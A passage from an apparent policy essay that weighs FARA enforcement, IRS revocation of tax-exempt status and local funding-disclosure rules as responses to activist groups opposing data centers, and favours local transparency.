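Critics worry about which groups the government would choose to prosecute. The NonProfit Times' *House Seeks Explanation on NRDC, China Connection*, about an earlier inquiry into an environmental group, explains that FARA's broad wording has made it cumbersome to apply and led to poor enforcement. When officials rarely enforce a broad law, they have a lot of freedom to pick defendants they dislike. Governments in Russia and Venezuela have also reportedly cited FARA to justify their own restrictions on foreign-funded charities.

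The objection applies more strongly to Smith's request that Bessent revoke tax-exempt status. The senators who wrote to Bessent cited Section 7217 of the tax code, which makes it a crime for senior executive branch officials to ask the IRS to audit or investigate a particular taxpayer. Congress wrote that rule to keep politicians from using audits against their enemies. A member of Congress may refer a group to the IRS, but Bessent can't simply order the agency to revoke the group's exemption.

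Nina Olson, who runs the Center for Taxpayer Rights, told NOTUS that the IRS would likely have to link the groups to terrorism to revoke their tax-exempt status. That seems too strong, since the IRS can also revoke an exemption after an ordinary audit, for instance if a charity campaigned for a candidate. She also warned, more convincingly, that a party that uses the tax code against its opponents may find it "used against you when you are out of power". House Republicans will be in that position in a month.

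A civil FARA inquiry would be the most proportionate step. The Justice Department could ask The People's Forum or CodePink what instructions they receive from Singham, and seek a court order requiring them to register if the answers warranted it. Registration wouldn't stop either group from publishing, but everything they published for Singham would carry a foreign-agent label. Donors, landlords and banks might react to the label without reading the filing.

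### Local transparency

Lyman's last recommendation is that state and local officials make sure the public knows who funds the groups that speak about data centers. This is the most useful of the three because counties and villages decide most of these cases. A rule that applied to both sides would cover a trade association as well as a socialist party, and would have helped the people in Cheyenne who wondered who had paid for a newspaper ad.

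A small town might apply such a rule clumsily. The Supreme Court has protected anonymous political leaflets since 1995, when it ruled in the case of an Ohio woman who had handed out leaflets against a school tax at a public meeting. A resident with a petition shouldn't have to disclose that someone lent her signs. Towns could avoid most of these problems by requiring disclosure only from organizations that spend more than a few thousand dollars on a particular project, and by asking the developer for the same information. They could also stop signing nondisclosure agreements with developers. Residents would then learn more about who wants what in their town than they have from any inquiry in Washington so far.
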